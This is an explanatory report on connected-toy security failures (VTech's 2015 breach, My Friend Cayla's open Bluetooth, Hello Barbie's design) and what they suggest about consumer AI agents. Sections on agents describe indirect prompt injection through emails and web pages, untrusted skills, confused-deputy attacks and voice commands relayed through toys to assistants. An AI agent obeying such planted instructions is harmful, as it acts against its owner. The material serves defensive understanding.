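# Security failures of connected toys and what they show about consumer AI agents

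## How a connected toy works, and how an AI agent resembles it

A connected toy exchanges data with a phone app or an internet service. Examples include dolls that answer questions, stuffed animals that play messages from a parent, and tablets for small children. Between 2014 and 2018, several such toys became notorious because outsiders could access the data their makers held on children, or could speak and listen through the toys.

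Consumer AI agents came later and are built in a similar way. A tool-using agent combines a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, with software that lets the model act, for example by sending email, browsing the web or making payments. Both the toy and the agent take a request in ordinary words and pass it along a chain of devices and companies, most of which the person at home doesn't see.

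### One sentence through a toy

Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) is the most useful account of how a connected toy works. Bouvet, a Scandinavian consultancy, examined three talking toys for the Norwegian Consumer Council: the doll My Friend Cayla, the robot i-Que and Mattel's Hello Barbie.

A family has to trust that a connected toy's microphone records only when the child means it to, and a physical control is the most reliable safeguard. Hello Barbie records while the child holds down a button on the belt, and Bouvet's measurements suggested that the button is wired to the microphone, so software alone could not switch it on. Cayla's necklace lights up when the microphone is on, but this helps only if somebody is looking. Newer toys also vary. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI toys for the consumer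 group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. One required the user to hold a button, another started at a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the speaker stopped, and a third kept its microphone on all the time.

The doll sends the sound to a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Two Bluetooth devices agree to connect in a step called pairing, which should include authentication, a check on who or what is connecting. Cayla had no such check. The doll appeared to phones as a hands-free headset, and any phone in range could connect while the doll was on and not already in use. Bouvet thought this would be easy to fix with a button on the toy that the owner presses during pairing or, more securely, a random passkey.

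Makers had reasons for leaving this out. The Bluetooth standard includes a pairing mode called "Just Works" that requires nothing from the user, though the standard's guidance notes the added risk. Lewis (2019), in *A technical review of connected toy security*, written for the security firm NCC Group, cited ease of use for children and the lack of a screen to show a code. Neither obstacle seems decisive. Lewis suggested that a toy could speak a one-time code through its loudspeaker for the owner to type into the app, or could store the identity of the owner's phone at first use and check for it afterwards.

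Hello Barbie connects directly to the home Wi-Fi instead of using Bluetooth. The FBI's 2017 public notice, *Internet-Connected Toys Could Present Privacy and Contact Concerns for Children*, describes both routes to the internet, direct by Wi-Fi or indirect through a phone. A stranger has to be near a Bluetooth toy to attack it, whereas a flaw in a Wi-Fi toy could in principle let someone attack it from anywhere in the world. Some Wi-Fi toys also open a small network of their own during setup. Shasha, Mahmoud and colleagues (2018) argue in *Playing With Danger* that this network should authenticate any device that joins it and encrypt the traffic so that only the two ends can read it.

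The phone app does Cayla's computing, and the family trusts it with whatever access the phone allows. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should get only the access its task needs. Cayla's Android app asked for the microphone and Bluetooth, which it needed, and also for the phone's photos, media and files. Shasha and colleagues warn that an app with more access than it needs can give an attacker a way to the phone's own microphone, camera or location.

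The app then sends the child's voice to an outside speech service. Bouvet saw data leave the phone during recording, in amounts consistent with compressed speech, and traced it to the town where the speech-recognition company Nuance had its main offices. Once the speech has been turned into text, the app looks for an answer on Wikipedia or the weather service Weather Underground. The app should encrypt all this traffic and check each server's digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the right one. Bouvet found that the app encrypted everything except its questions to the weather service, so a child's question about rain would have gone out in readable form.

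With other toys, the maker or a partner keeps the recordings. Hello Barbie sent them to ToyTalk, Mattel's speech partner, and parents could log in to ToyTalk's website to play or delete them. The password check at login is also authentication, here of a person. Authorisation is a separate check on what an identified user may see or do. A website can authenticate parents properly and still fail at authorisation if any parent who logs in can open another family's recordings.

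Several things can go wrong on the server, and they need separate remedies:

- **Stored passwords.** A careful company never keeps the password itself. It keeps a hash, the output of a scrambling procedure that is easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse, and at each login it scrambles what the user types and compares the results. It should also add a random value, a salt, for each user, so that identical passwords give different hashes and a thief cannot look them all up in one prepared table.
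- **SQL injection.** SQL is the language in which websites query databases. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query, the database may run part of that typing as a command, and the visitor can read or change the data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, names the standard cure, the parameterised query, which keeps typed text apart from commands whatever the text contains.
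- **An exposed database.** Here no trick is necessary, because anyone on the internet can reach the database and read it without logging in.
- **Cloud file storage.** Companies often keep bulky files such as photographs and voice messages outside the database, in space they rent from a cloud provider, where each file has its own web address. The storage service has to check permission before it hands over a file. Otherwise the address alone is enough.

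Basic failures of this kind were common. *Security and Privacy Analyses of Internet of Things Children's Toys* (2018) presented case studies of three toys and found missing encryption or authentication in their connections to the makers' cloud servers. Lewis looked at seven toys in 2019, and none of the accompanying websites had a password policy. Some sent usernames and passwords unencrypted.

The answer travels back from the service to the app, then over Bluetooth to the toy's loudspeaker. The child trusts the voice that comes out, so the toy should play only sound from its owner's app or its maker. For a Bluetooth toy, this depends entirely on the earlier pairing check.

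Vulnerability disclosure, a safeguard outside the chain, requires a maker to publish a way for outsiders to report flaws and to act on those reports. Shasha and colleagues sent their findings to the makers of all eleven toys they tested. The maker of Wiggy Piggy Bank answered quickly and looked into fixes, while Anki dismissed the findings on its Cozmo robot as "unsolicited ideas". The makers of four toys sent only automatic replies, and most of the others had not responded after six months.

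### One request through an agent

Connected toys have since become more like AI agents. Hello Barbie could hold only a constrained conversation. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes how current toys, such as those from Curio and Bondu, run on the same kind of language model as chatbots for adults, hold open-ended conversations and remember earlier sessions. A research prototype in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) goes further. It turns speech into text and speaks its replies, but otherwise works roughly as an AI agent does. It gives the model the twelve latest messages and a running summary of the earlier ones, retrieves passages from stored documents, and can call tools.

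*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's parts as a model, tools, outside data, memory and a planning process. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, combines these parts in a consumer product. It runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes the components that a request passes through.

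Suppose the owner sends a message asking the agent to read an email from school and put the dates of a trip in the calendar. The message arrives at a gateway, which manages connections and should authenticate the sender. A runtime splits the task into steps and passes them to a language model, which may run on the servers of an outside company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model chooses a tool that opens the mailbox. The tool returns the email's text, which is added to the model's input along with anything relevant from the agent's stored memory. The model then calls a second tool to add the trip to the calendar, and the owner gets a reply.

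Much of this is familiar from the toy:

| In the toy | In the agent | What ought to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing with a phone | Linking the gateway to a device or chat account | Authentication |
| The app's access to the phone | The agent's access to files, mail and payments | Least privilege |
| Parent accounts on a server | User accounts on a gateway or hosted service | Authentication and authorisation |
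| Outside speech service | Outside model provider | Encryption, and limits on what the provider may keep |
| Stored recordings | Stored conversations and memory | A closed database and a limit on how long data stays |

The comparison in the first row is close to literal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission by the AI search company Perplexity to the US standards agency NIST, warn that attackers can exploit OpenClaw's pairing step if its access control is weak. They also say that the gateway's exposure to the internet depends on how it is hosted, regardless of what the model does. The owner of a locally run agent often hosts it, and so takes on work that a toy company's engineers were supposed to do.

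Password hashing is less suited to an agent. A hash is useful for checking a secret that someone else presents, but an agent has to present secrets itself, to the mail service or the bank. It therefore needs them in usable form, and a thief who copies them can use them at once.

Three links in the agent have no real counterpart in the toys of 2014 to 2018.

An AI agent can take instructions from outside content, such as the email in the example, which a stranger could have written. Prompt injection is text or speech that a language model takes as instructions although neither its user nor its operator gave them. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model, and indirect when the attacker plants the words in a web page, document or message that the agent will read later. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes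 the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally merge the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input. SQL injection has a similar cause, but language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Cayla also fetched outside text, from Wikipedia, but a doctored article could at worst make the doll say something false or unpleasant.

A **skill** is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent new instructions or abilities. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources. The agent sees the name and description of every installed skill and loads the rest when a task seems to need it. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to read through any others first. Li and colleagues note that skills and plug-ins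 run with the agent's own privileges. Toys also received new features through their apps, but these normally came from the maker.

**Authority to act.** Some toys could do a little more than talk. Shasha and colleagues found that an unauthorised person could steer the Sphero BB-8 robot. An agent, by contrast, has standing permission to act in its owner's name. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts this delegated authority first among the differences between agents and chatbots. It makes possible the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access tricks a program with more access into acting for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk tasks.

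A leak of an AI agent's stored conversations harms a family in much the same way that leaks of toy recordings did. But unlike the toys, an agent uses what it has stored to make later decisions, so one planted or mistaken entry in its memory can affect sessions long afterwards.

### Two senses of voice injection

Voice injection means making a device speak or obey words that do not come from its owner or maker. In toys, the common problem was making the device speak such words. Which?'s *Connected toys safety* (2017) reported that a stranger could talk to a child through the Furby Connect, the i-Que robot, the Toy-Fi Teddy and CloudPets, in each case because the Bluetooth connection required no password or PIN. Auditors hired by the Mozilla Foundation (2025) examined ten popular connected toys and concluded that many could still let outsiders spy on families or manipulate what children hear.

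One missing authentication check can let someone both play sound through a toy and give orders to another device. Lewis connected without authentication to two karaoke toys and found that they would play anything, including spoken commands to a digital assistant in the same room. Lewis also described, but did not test, a scenario in which someone outside a house uses a toy to get a smart lock opened. In that scenario the toy only plays the command and the assistant carries it out, so the possible damage depends on what the household has connected to the assistant. When the assistant runs on a language model, spoken orders of this kind are also prompt injection.

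### The cases

- **2015:** VTech, whose children's database an intruder entered through a website.
- **2014–2017:** My Friend Cayla and Hello Barbie, the two dolls in Bouvet's test.
- **2016–2018:** CloudPets, with an exposed database, unanswered warnings and an unprotected toy.
- **2026:** Bondu and Eiliko, toys built on language models.
- **2024–2026:** Rabbit r1, OpenClaw and Moltbook, consumer agents with weak access control.
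- **2017–2026:** assistants that take orders from a stranger's words.

The questions for all of them are which of the toys' failures recur in agents, and which of the legal and engineering remedies that followed the toy cases carried over.

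## VTech, 2015: a children's database entered through a website

In November 2015 an intruder copied the records of millions of parents and children from VTech, a Hong Kong company that makes cordless phones and electronic toys. The intruder got in through a website rather than a toy. The breach led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to bring its first children's privacy case over internet-connected toys.

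### What VTech asked families for

VTech sold tablets, toy laptops and similar devices, generally for children aged three to nine, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Provider of ‘Connected Toys’ VTech Settles Federal Privacy Complaint*. The company also ran three online services for the families who bought them, and the FTC later described what data each service collected.

Learning Lodge worked like an app store where parents downloaded apps, games and e-books to their child's device. To register, a parent gave a full name, home address, email address, password, and a secret question and answer for recovering the password. The parent also entered the child's name, date of birth and gender.

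Kid Connect was a messaging app that linked a child's tablet to a parent's phone. Children could exchange texts, photos and voice recordings with contacts a parent had approved, and post on a shared bulletin board. To set it up, the parent first needed a Learning Lodge account, then chose usernames and a password for Kid Connect and added profile photos of themselves and the child.

Planet VTech was a website for games and chat. It required the child's first name, login name, password and full date of birth, as well as details about the parent.

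Some of this information had little to do with the service. A British father asked the technology news site Motherboard why VTech needed his address "just so I can download a couple of free books". VTech had also linked each child's record to a parent's record, so anyone who held both could work out the child's full name and address. The security researcher Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, calculated in *When children are breached* that the children in the stolen files were five years old on average when their accounts were created.

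### The break-in

The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Connected toy manufacturer improves safeguards to adequately protect children's information* (2018), which draws on a forensic investigation commissioned by VTech's lawyers. The intruder used SQL injection to enter a VTech system on a server hosted by an outside company. VTech had left working passwords for its live systems in a test environment, and the intruder used these and a compromised administrator account to reach the customer databases. The Canadian investigators called SQL injection a well-known and commonly exploited weakness. VTech did not regularly test for it, and so had not applied the standard remedies.

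The stolen data included parents' names, home addresses, email addresses, passwords and security questions, and children's names, birthdays and genders. A few days after the first news story, the intruder told Motherboard that he had also downloaded more than 190 gigabytes of photos from Kid Connect. Many of the photos were blank or duplicates, so the number of real portraits is unclear. He shared 3,832 image files with Motherboard as proof, along with chat logs and a recording that appeared to be of a child's voice. Most or all of this material could be traced to particular usernames.

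VTech had protected the data unevenly:

- **Parents' passwords.** The database labelled them as encrypted, but Hunt found that VTech had only hashed them, using an old and weak procedure called MD5 and no salt. An ordinary web search for the first hash in the file turned up the password behind it.
- **Security questions and answers.** VTech kept these in readable text. They may be more damaging to lose than a password, since a parent can change a password but not a birthplace or a first school.
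- **Children's passwords.** These were also in readable text. Hunt was less troubled by this, because a small child's password is unlikely to open an email or shopping account.
- **Photos and voice recordings.** VTech had encrypted them, but the FTC found that a database the intruder reached also contained the decryption keys.

According to Time, VTech said it had not encrypted the chat logs, but the Canadian investigators list them among the encrypted data. VTech also said it stored only undelivered messages, and only for 30 days. Yet Boing Boing's *Vtech toy data-breach gets worse* (2015) quotes Motherboard's report of a sample that went back to December 2014 and included a child's message from Christmas Day. So either the 30-day rule did not cover everything or VTech did not follow it.

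In *No, VTech cannot simply absolve itself of security responsibility*, Hunt described another flaw in VTech's service, an authorisation failure that required no break-in. Hunt opened two accounts and, while logged in to one, could read the other's data.

### How VTech found out

The intruder went to Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, a journalist at Motherboard, instead of to VTech. He told Motherboard that he thought the company "would never listen" and might try to cover up the breach. The journalist's own experience gives this some support. Hunt recounts that Franceschi-Bicchierai tried for days to get someone at VTech to discuss the problem, and that staff replied several times but only redirected him.

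Franceschi-Bicchierai asked Hunt to check whether the data was real. Hunt wrote to 18 Have I Been Pwned subscribers whose details appeared in the files, and all six who answered within a day confirmed them.

VTech's notice dates the intrusion to 14 November and its discovery to 24 November. The company admitted to Motherboard that it had not known about the intrusion "until you alerted us". The Canadian investigators found that VTech had intended to install an intrusion detection system but had not yet done so.

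VTech emailed customers and issued a press release on 27 November. The release did not mention how many records were involved, how weakly the passwords were stored or that the data identified children. VTech also told Motherboard that it had immediately changed its security settings to prevent further attacks. Hunt found that the sites still had serious holes and urged the company to take them offline. Within days, VTech had suspended Learning Lodge and about a dozen websites. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada dates the unauthorised access from 12 to 29 November, so it seems to have continued for two days after VTech told its customers.

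### How many families

The published figures vary because they cover different things. Motherboard's first story reported almost 5 million parents but only about 200,000 children, because the intruder's first files on children came from Planet VTech and similar websites. Days later VTech added the much larger number of child profiles on Learning Lodge. *UK Police Make Arrest in Connection With VTech Hacking* (Kerner, 2015) gives worldwide totals of 4,854,209 parent accounts and 6.3 million child profiles, while Fortune (2015) puts the number of children at 6.4 million. The FTC (2018) counted only American accounts.

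| Count | Parents or other adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Files that Hunt examined | 4.83 million email addresses | 227,622 records |
| VTech's worldwide total, from Kerner | 4.85 million | 6.3 million |
| US Learning Lodge accounts, from the FTC | about 2.25 million | nearly 3 million, about 638,000 of them with Kid Connect accounts |
| US Planet VTech accounts, from the FTC | about 134,000 | 130,000 |
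| Canada, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | over 237,000 | over 316,000 |

The worldwide total is best read as an upper limit, because VTech could not determine exactly what the intruder had copied and assumed he could have taken everything on the compromised servers. The Canadian investigators approved of this caution, which was necessary partly because VTech had kept too few security logs.

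### What became of the intruder

On 15 December 2015, British police arrested a 21-year-old man in Bracknell, west of London. They suspected him of two offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's anti-hacking law, iTnews reported in *VTech hacking suspect arrested in UK*. Motherboard could not establish whether he was its source. The Canadian report, however, states that police had arrested the intruder and that the data had been recovered from his devices.

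The outcome is less certain. Rhysider, who makes the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, found that VTech had updated its public FAQ in December 2016 to say that the man had received a police caution the month before. In England, a caution is a formal warning that goes on record without a trial. Rhysider doubted VTech's account because the police usually reserve cautions for minor crimes, and wondered whether the company had mistyped the year.

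The intruder said from the start that he would neither sell nor publish the data. Hunt told Fortune, "I wouldn't trust him", but about two years later Rhysider had still not seen the files on any criminal marketplace. A VTech spokeswoman told Courthouse News that all copies had been retrieved or destroyed, but this can only refer to the copies VTech knew about. The intruder believed that other people could have taken the same data before him, and VTech would have struggled to rule that out because its logs were so poor.

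### The new terms of use

VTech brought the main functions of Learning Lodge back online on 23 January 2016. Motherboard's *Hacked Toy Company VTech’s TOS Now Says It’s Not Liable for Hacks* then reported on the service's terms and conditions, dated 24 December 2015. Customers now had to agree that whatever they sent "may be intercepted or later acquired by unauthorized parties". The terms also limited VTech's liability to the price, if any, that the customer had paid for the device or software.

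VTech replied that no online company can guarantee it will never be hacked, and that such limits are common on the web. James Denaro, a lawyer and computer scientist, partly agreed, telling Motherboard that the clause looked awkward after a breach but was otherwise "perfectly reasonable". Most other commentary was hostile. Hunt accepted that some risk always remains, but argued that a company cannot pass responsibility to parents through terms that nobody reads. Hunt suggested that VTech print the warning on the box instead.

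The more practical objection was that the clause might be unenforceable. Angela Campbell, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought it would probably be invalid in the United States, because the children's privacy law requires companies to protect children's data. Ot van Daalen, a Dutch privacy lawyer, said the same of European law. The digital-rights group EFF agreed that the terms might be unenforceable in both places. IT Pro's *Data regulator casts doubt on new VTech T&Cs* reported that the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, first declined to comment but then said that organisations handling personal data "are responsible for keeping that data secure".

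VTech may not have needed the clause. Several American parents sued the company, and in July 2017 a judge dismissed their combined case because they could not show that the 2015 breach had harmed them. According to Rhysider, the judge cited Motherboard's reporting that the intruder had no malicious plans for the data. Under that reasoning, families have little to sue over unless a thief misuses their data and they can prove it.

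### The FTC's complaint

Regulators did not have to prove that kind of harm. On 8 January 2018 the Department of Justice filed a complaint against VTech on the FTC's behalf, together with a settlement. Most of the charges fell under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the rule that implements it, which the FTC has since amended. COPPA applies to online services that collect personal information from children under 13.

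**Notice.** COPPA requires a company to tell parents directly what it collects from children and how it uses the information. The FTC alleged that VTech sent parents no such notice about Kid Connect and did not link to its privacy policy everywhere the app collected data. According to the complaint, as summarised in National Law Review's *VTech Settlement Resolves COPPA Allegations in FTC's First Connected Toy Case* (2018), the registration pages had a link in small blue type in the bottom right-hand corner. The policy omitted VTech's postal and email addresses, a full description of the information the company collected from children, and parents' right to review or delete that information.

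A company must obtain parental consent in a way that gives reasonable assurance that the person consenting is a parent. The FTC alleged that VTech had no way to check whether the person who set up a Kid Connect account was a parent or a child.

**Security.** COPPA also requires reasonable procedures to protect children's data. The FTC alleged that VTech lacked:

- a comprehensive security programme
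- adequate separation between its test environment and its live website
- a system to detect intruders
- a tool to notice when someone was copying personal data out of the network
- completed tests for well-known weaknesses such as SQL injection
- reasonable security guidance or training for employees

Separating test systems from live ones matters because companies often guard test systems less carefully. Proper separation could have stopped VTech's intruder from reaching the families' data, though it would not have kept him out of the test environment. An alarm might have cut the theft short. Test systems also feature in the CloudPets case.

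VTech told parents in its privacy policy that "in most cases" their registration data would be sent over HTTPS, the standard encrypted connection between a browser and a website. The FTC alleged that VTech encrypted none of this data in transit, and it brought the charge under the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The charge did not concern stored data such as the photos, which VTech had encrypted.

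VTech never admitted these allegations, and no court tested them. The technical ones are still well supported. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, relying partly on VTech's own forensic investigation, independently reported the missing tests, the live passwords in the test environment, the lack of monitoring and the unencrypted communications.

The complaint did not charge VTech with collecting too much data or keeping it too long, although the COPPA rule has provisions on both. This seems a significant gap. If VTech had not asked for home addresses, the intruder could not have linked a child's photo to one. He also could not have taken a year of messages if VTech had deleted them after 30 days, as it claimed to.

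### The settlement and the Canadian findings

Under the proposed order accompanying the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff’s Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018), VTech agreed to pay a civil penalty of $650,000. The order permanently forbids the company to break the COPPA rule or misrepresent how it protects data. VTech must also run a written security programme. It has to put named employees in charge, assess its risks, test its safeguards and choose service providers that can protect the data they receive.

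An independent professional must assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Each assessor must certify that the programme works well enough to give reasonable assurance that personal information is safe. VTech must send the first assessment to the FTC, but it only has to keep later ones on file and provide them within ten days if the FTC asks. The order does not require VTech to publish any of them.

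When VTech (2018) announced the settlement, it said that it "does not admit any violations of law or liability". It called the matters "long-resolved" and the charges about notice and consent "certain technical issues". Calling the consent charge "technical" plays it down, since without a check on consent a child could have set up the account alone.

VTech's claim that it had already fixed its security has better support. The Canadian investigators found that VTech had started regular vulnerability tests and software updates, cut the number of people with administrator access, and limited what each administrator could access. It had strengthened the encryption of stored data and begun to encrypt data in transit. It had centralised its security logs and started to monitor traffic leaving its network. A new data security board was to oversee annual staff training and risk assessments.

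On this basis the Canadian office called the complaint "well-founded and resolved". VTech had broken Canadian privacy law by failing to protect the data, but had since done enough to reduce the risk of another breach. The office was confident of this partly because of the audits that the FTC had secured. The American and Canadian regulators had worked on the case together and with Hong Kong's privacy commissioner.

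The Canadian report also lists the last four digits and expiry dates of parents' cards among the data on the compromised servers, which qualifies VTech's early assurance that its database contained no credit card information. Those details could make a fraudulent email to a parent more convincing, though they are not enough to make a payment.

### Whether $650,000 was a serious penalty

The Register's *VTech hack fallout* divided the penalty by the roughly three million American children and got about 22 cents each. Dividing by VTech's worldwide total gives about 10 cents, though an American penalty was never meant to cover children in France or Canada. There is also a case for counting only the roughly 638,000 American children who used Kid Connect, since the charges about notice and consent concerned that service. That gives about a dollar each.

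All three figures are low for a child's name, birthday and home address, and none of the money went to the families as compensation. The penalty also looks small beside VTech's revenue, which Motherboard put at almost $2 billion, so $650,000 was roughly three hours of sales. When Hunt criticised the new terms of use, the European Union was planning fines for data breaches of up to 4 per cent of a company's gross revenue, or nearly $80 million for VTech. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a twentieth of it would still have been several times what VTech paid.

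Investors do not seem to have punished VTech for long either. Its shares fell 13 per cent after the breach but recovered within three months, according to Rhysider.

The consumer group Consumer Reports (2018) nevertheless welcomed the FTC's action, and the money was arguably the less important part of the settlement. Two decades of outside assessments probably cost more than the penalty, and a company that expects them has a reason to keep fixing its systems after the news coverage ends. That reason is stronger if the FTC asks to see the later reports.

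## My Friend Cayla and Hello Barbie, 2014–2017: two talking dolls put through the same test

VTech's intruder got in through a website, but My Friend Cayla's weakness was in the doll itself. Anyone nearby with a phone could speak and listen through it. Hello Barbie, which Mattel launched in 2015, was in principle open to attack from anywhere in the world, but its microphone was much harder to misuse. Bouvet tested both dolls in 2016, along with the i-Que robot, so the two dolls' designs can be compared fairly directly.

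### A headset inside a toy

Genesis Toys of Los Angeles made both Cayla and i-Que. ToyQuest, also of Los Angeles, provided the app, and Vivid distributed the toys in the UK, Germany, France and several other European countries. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), which drew on Bouvet's test, Cayla cost about $70 and i-Que about $120, and the packaging recommended both for children aged four and up. Cayla chatted about flowers and cooking and i-Que about science, but the two toys worked the same way.

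Cayla had a microphone and a loudspeaker, and the phone did the processing. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm founded by Ken Munro, did much of the early security research on the doll. Munro (2015), in *Making children's toys swear*, described Cayla as a Bluetooth headset dressed up as a doll and noted that you could make phone calls by holding it to your ear.

When a child asked a question, the app first looked for a match in a database of stock questions and answers on the phone. If it found none, it sent keywords to Wikipedia and the doll read out the result. The app also had a list of about 1,500 forbidden words. If the child used one, or a Wikipedia article contained one, Cayla replied that it didn't want to talk about that. The British list included "gay marriage". The Norwegian list included the words for "homosexual" and "atheism" but not those for "heterosexual" or "Christianity".

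Some of the stock answers sounded like advertising. Cayla told children that working at Toys R Us would be great fun and that it loved Disney's *The Little Mermaid*. ToyQuest had a licensing agreement with Disney. The Norwegian Consumer Council thought these answers might break the rules on advertising to children.

Under this design, whoever controlled the phone controlled what Cayla said. The doll had no way to tell the family's phone from anyone else's.

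### The swearing doll and the maker's fix

In January 2015 Munro listed four ways to misuse Cayla:

- Someone with access to the child's phone or tablet could rewrite the stock answers.
- Someone on the network between the phone and the internet could change the questions and answers on their way.
- Someone could tamper with the doll itself.
- Another phone could connect to the doll once the family's phone had gone out of range.

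Pen Test Partners used the first of these to make Cayla swear, and Munro demonstrated this for the BBC's *What did she say?!*. Vivid told the BBC that this was an isolated example by a specialist team, but that it would consider the information because it could upgrade the app.

Vivid was partly right, since rewriting the doll's answers required some skill and access to the child's own device. Munro thought most children's devices had a simple PIN or none, however. Someone could also connect a second phone to the doll without any skill.

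Genesis responded by encrypting the database of phrases. In *My Friend Cayla. Updated app; Updated security fails*, Munro's colleague Lodge (2015) examined the 3 June version of the app and found that it included the decryption key. The key was the same in every copy, so anyone who downloaded the app had it. Lodge concluded that the maker had "misunderstood the attack".

Better encryption would not have been enough either. Lodge recommended giving each phone a different key, storing it where other programs could not read it, and encrypting traffic between the app and the internet. Genesis had tried to protect the data on the family's phone, but the doll would speak words sent from any phone. As long as the doll had no pairing PIN of its own, an attacker could use a second phone with an older copy of the app.

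In November, *New, easier ways to make My Friend Cayla swear* (Gee, 2015) described a simpler method, built on work by another researcher, Tim Medin, that made Cayla read out whatever Gee had written, including swear words. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, follows Munro in dating the failure of the fix to November 2015, but the fix had already failed by 22 June, the date of Lodge's post, less than three weeks after that update.

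Genesis improved the app's encryption but not the doll's Bluetooth pairing. Lodge had found that the Android app sent its Wikipedia requests unencrypted, whereas the Norwegian version that Bouvet tested in 2016 encrypted them. That year Genesis also released a new model, Party Time Cayla, with the same unprotected Bluetooth connection. By then, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council, a Genesis representative had told the Wall Street Journal that the company had fixed the flaws.

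### Bouvet's test with ordinary phones

Bouvet tested how hard it would be for a stranger to connect to the toys, using ordinary phones and a tablet. Its testers put new batteries in Cayla and i-Que, started at a distance and moved the phone closer until it connected, repeating each test three times. Bouvet did not try more powerful transmitters, so a determined attacker could probably connect from farther away than its testers did.

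The toys had no pairing check, and each appeared in the phone's list of nearby devices under an easily recognised name. Some Bluetooth devices are visible only briefly after someone switches them on, but Cayla and i-Que were still visible after 30 minutes. The microphone light was the only sign that a stranger might be using the toy.

The range depended heavily on whether the phone had connected to the toy before:

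| Between phone and toy | Phone that had never connected | Phone that had connected before |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | up to 13 metres | 20 metres |
| Double-pane window | about 1 metre | about 5 metres |
| Concrete wall, about 20 cm thick | no connection | connected, with good sound |

The window figures are probably the most relevant to a family at home. A stranger with a new phone would have had to stand almost against the glass to connect, but once the phone had connected, Bouvet could still make out speech in the room from 10 metres outside the window. A visitor who had connected to the doll once could have reconnected later from further away. The result for concrete is less certain, because the signal may have gone around the wall.

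Other sources give slightly different distances. The maker stated a range of 10 metres, the Norwegian Consumer Council rounded Bouvet's findings to 15 metres, and the French regulator later referred to a phone nine metres away. Someone in the next flat or the front garden might have been able to connect at any of these distances.

After connecting to the toys, the testers used free apps to turn them into recording devices. With a second phone, they could also hold a conversation through the toy, the simplest form of voice injection. Bouvet called this "very easy" and said that it needed little technical know-how, so it evidently did not require the specialist team Vivid had mentioned.

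### "Just Works" pairing

Bouvet also opened Cayla to see whether its hardware could have supported a safer connection. The Bluetooth module supported Secure Simple Pairing, a part of the Bluetooth standard that offers several ways to connect two devices, some more secure than others. The safer ones require the user to do something, such as enter a code, to show that both devices are in the right hands, a step that "Just Works" omits.

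A "Just Works" connection can still be hard to eavesdrop on. Bouvet considered standard Bluetooth largely safe once two devices have connected. Encryption keeps a third party from listening to the link, but it doesn't help if the stranger's phone is the one connected to the doll.

The standard's guidance describes makers who choose this mode as having "accepted the increased risk of security attacks". The Norwegian Consumer Council quoted this guidance and took Cayla's use of the mode as a sign that its manufacturers had accepted that risk. Perhaps nobody at Genesis had thought about the risk in 2014, but the description is fair for 2016, when Genesis released Party Time Cayla after knowing about the problem for more than a year.

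Bouvet rated a passkey safer than a button because someone could press a button by accident. It presented the choice as a trade-off of security against cost and ease of use.

Either remedy would have kept out a stranger in the street, but not necessarily someone in the house, since a sibling can press a button too. Munro (2015), in *Fight! Fight! Hello Barbie vs My Friend Cayla*, worried about an "evil brother" who pairs his own device with the doll in place of his sister's. But parents have other ways of dealing with siblings, and a flaw that only a family member can use is much less serious. The CloudPets toys had the same pairing fault as Cayla.

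### Hello Barbie and its button

Mattel developed Hello Barbie with ToyTalk, a San Francisco start-up, and released it in North America in November 2015. Before the release, Munro compared the announced design with Cayla's and guessed that ToyTalk would process speech on its own servers. Munro thought this would be safer in one way, because the child's phone would hold no database of answers for attackers to rewrite. But the accounts parents would use to access the recordings would give attackers a new target.

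Hello Barbie relied on ToyTalk's servers to choose each reply from more than 8,000 recorded lines, according to the security firm Somerset Recon's *Hello Barbie Security* (2015). The doll fetched nothing from Wikipedia. It needed a phone only during setup, to connect to Wi-Fi and a parent's account, so a passer-by could not take it over and use it as a headset.

Bouvet could learn less about Hello Barbie than about the other two toys because it could not decrypt the traffic between the doll and ToyTalk, which is reassuring in itself. It also found no way to break in, but warned that researchers might find one later, when the company had stopped updating the software. The packaging gave some reason for concern, since it stated that the app service could be ended after 15 October 2018.

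The main difference between the dolls was Hello Barbie's belt button. Bouvet wanted to know whether the button physically controlled the microphone or only told the software to start recording. Several parts on the circuit board had no labels, so the testers could not tell by looking. They measured the voltage between the button and the microphone, which was 1 volt when the button was up and zero when it was pressed. Bouvet therefore thought it very likely that the connection was in the hardware.

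If so, even an attacker who took complete control of the doll's software could not have listened to a room at will. Bouvet then stated as a certainty that no software attack would ever work without the button, but its first, more cautious wording was better. The evidence is good, but it comes from a single kind of measurement on a board that the testers could not fully identify. The doll's lights would have offered much weaker protection, because software controlled them and an attacker could in principle have switched them off.

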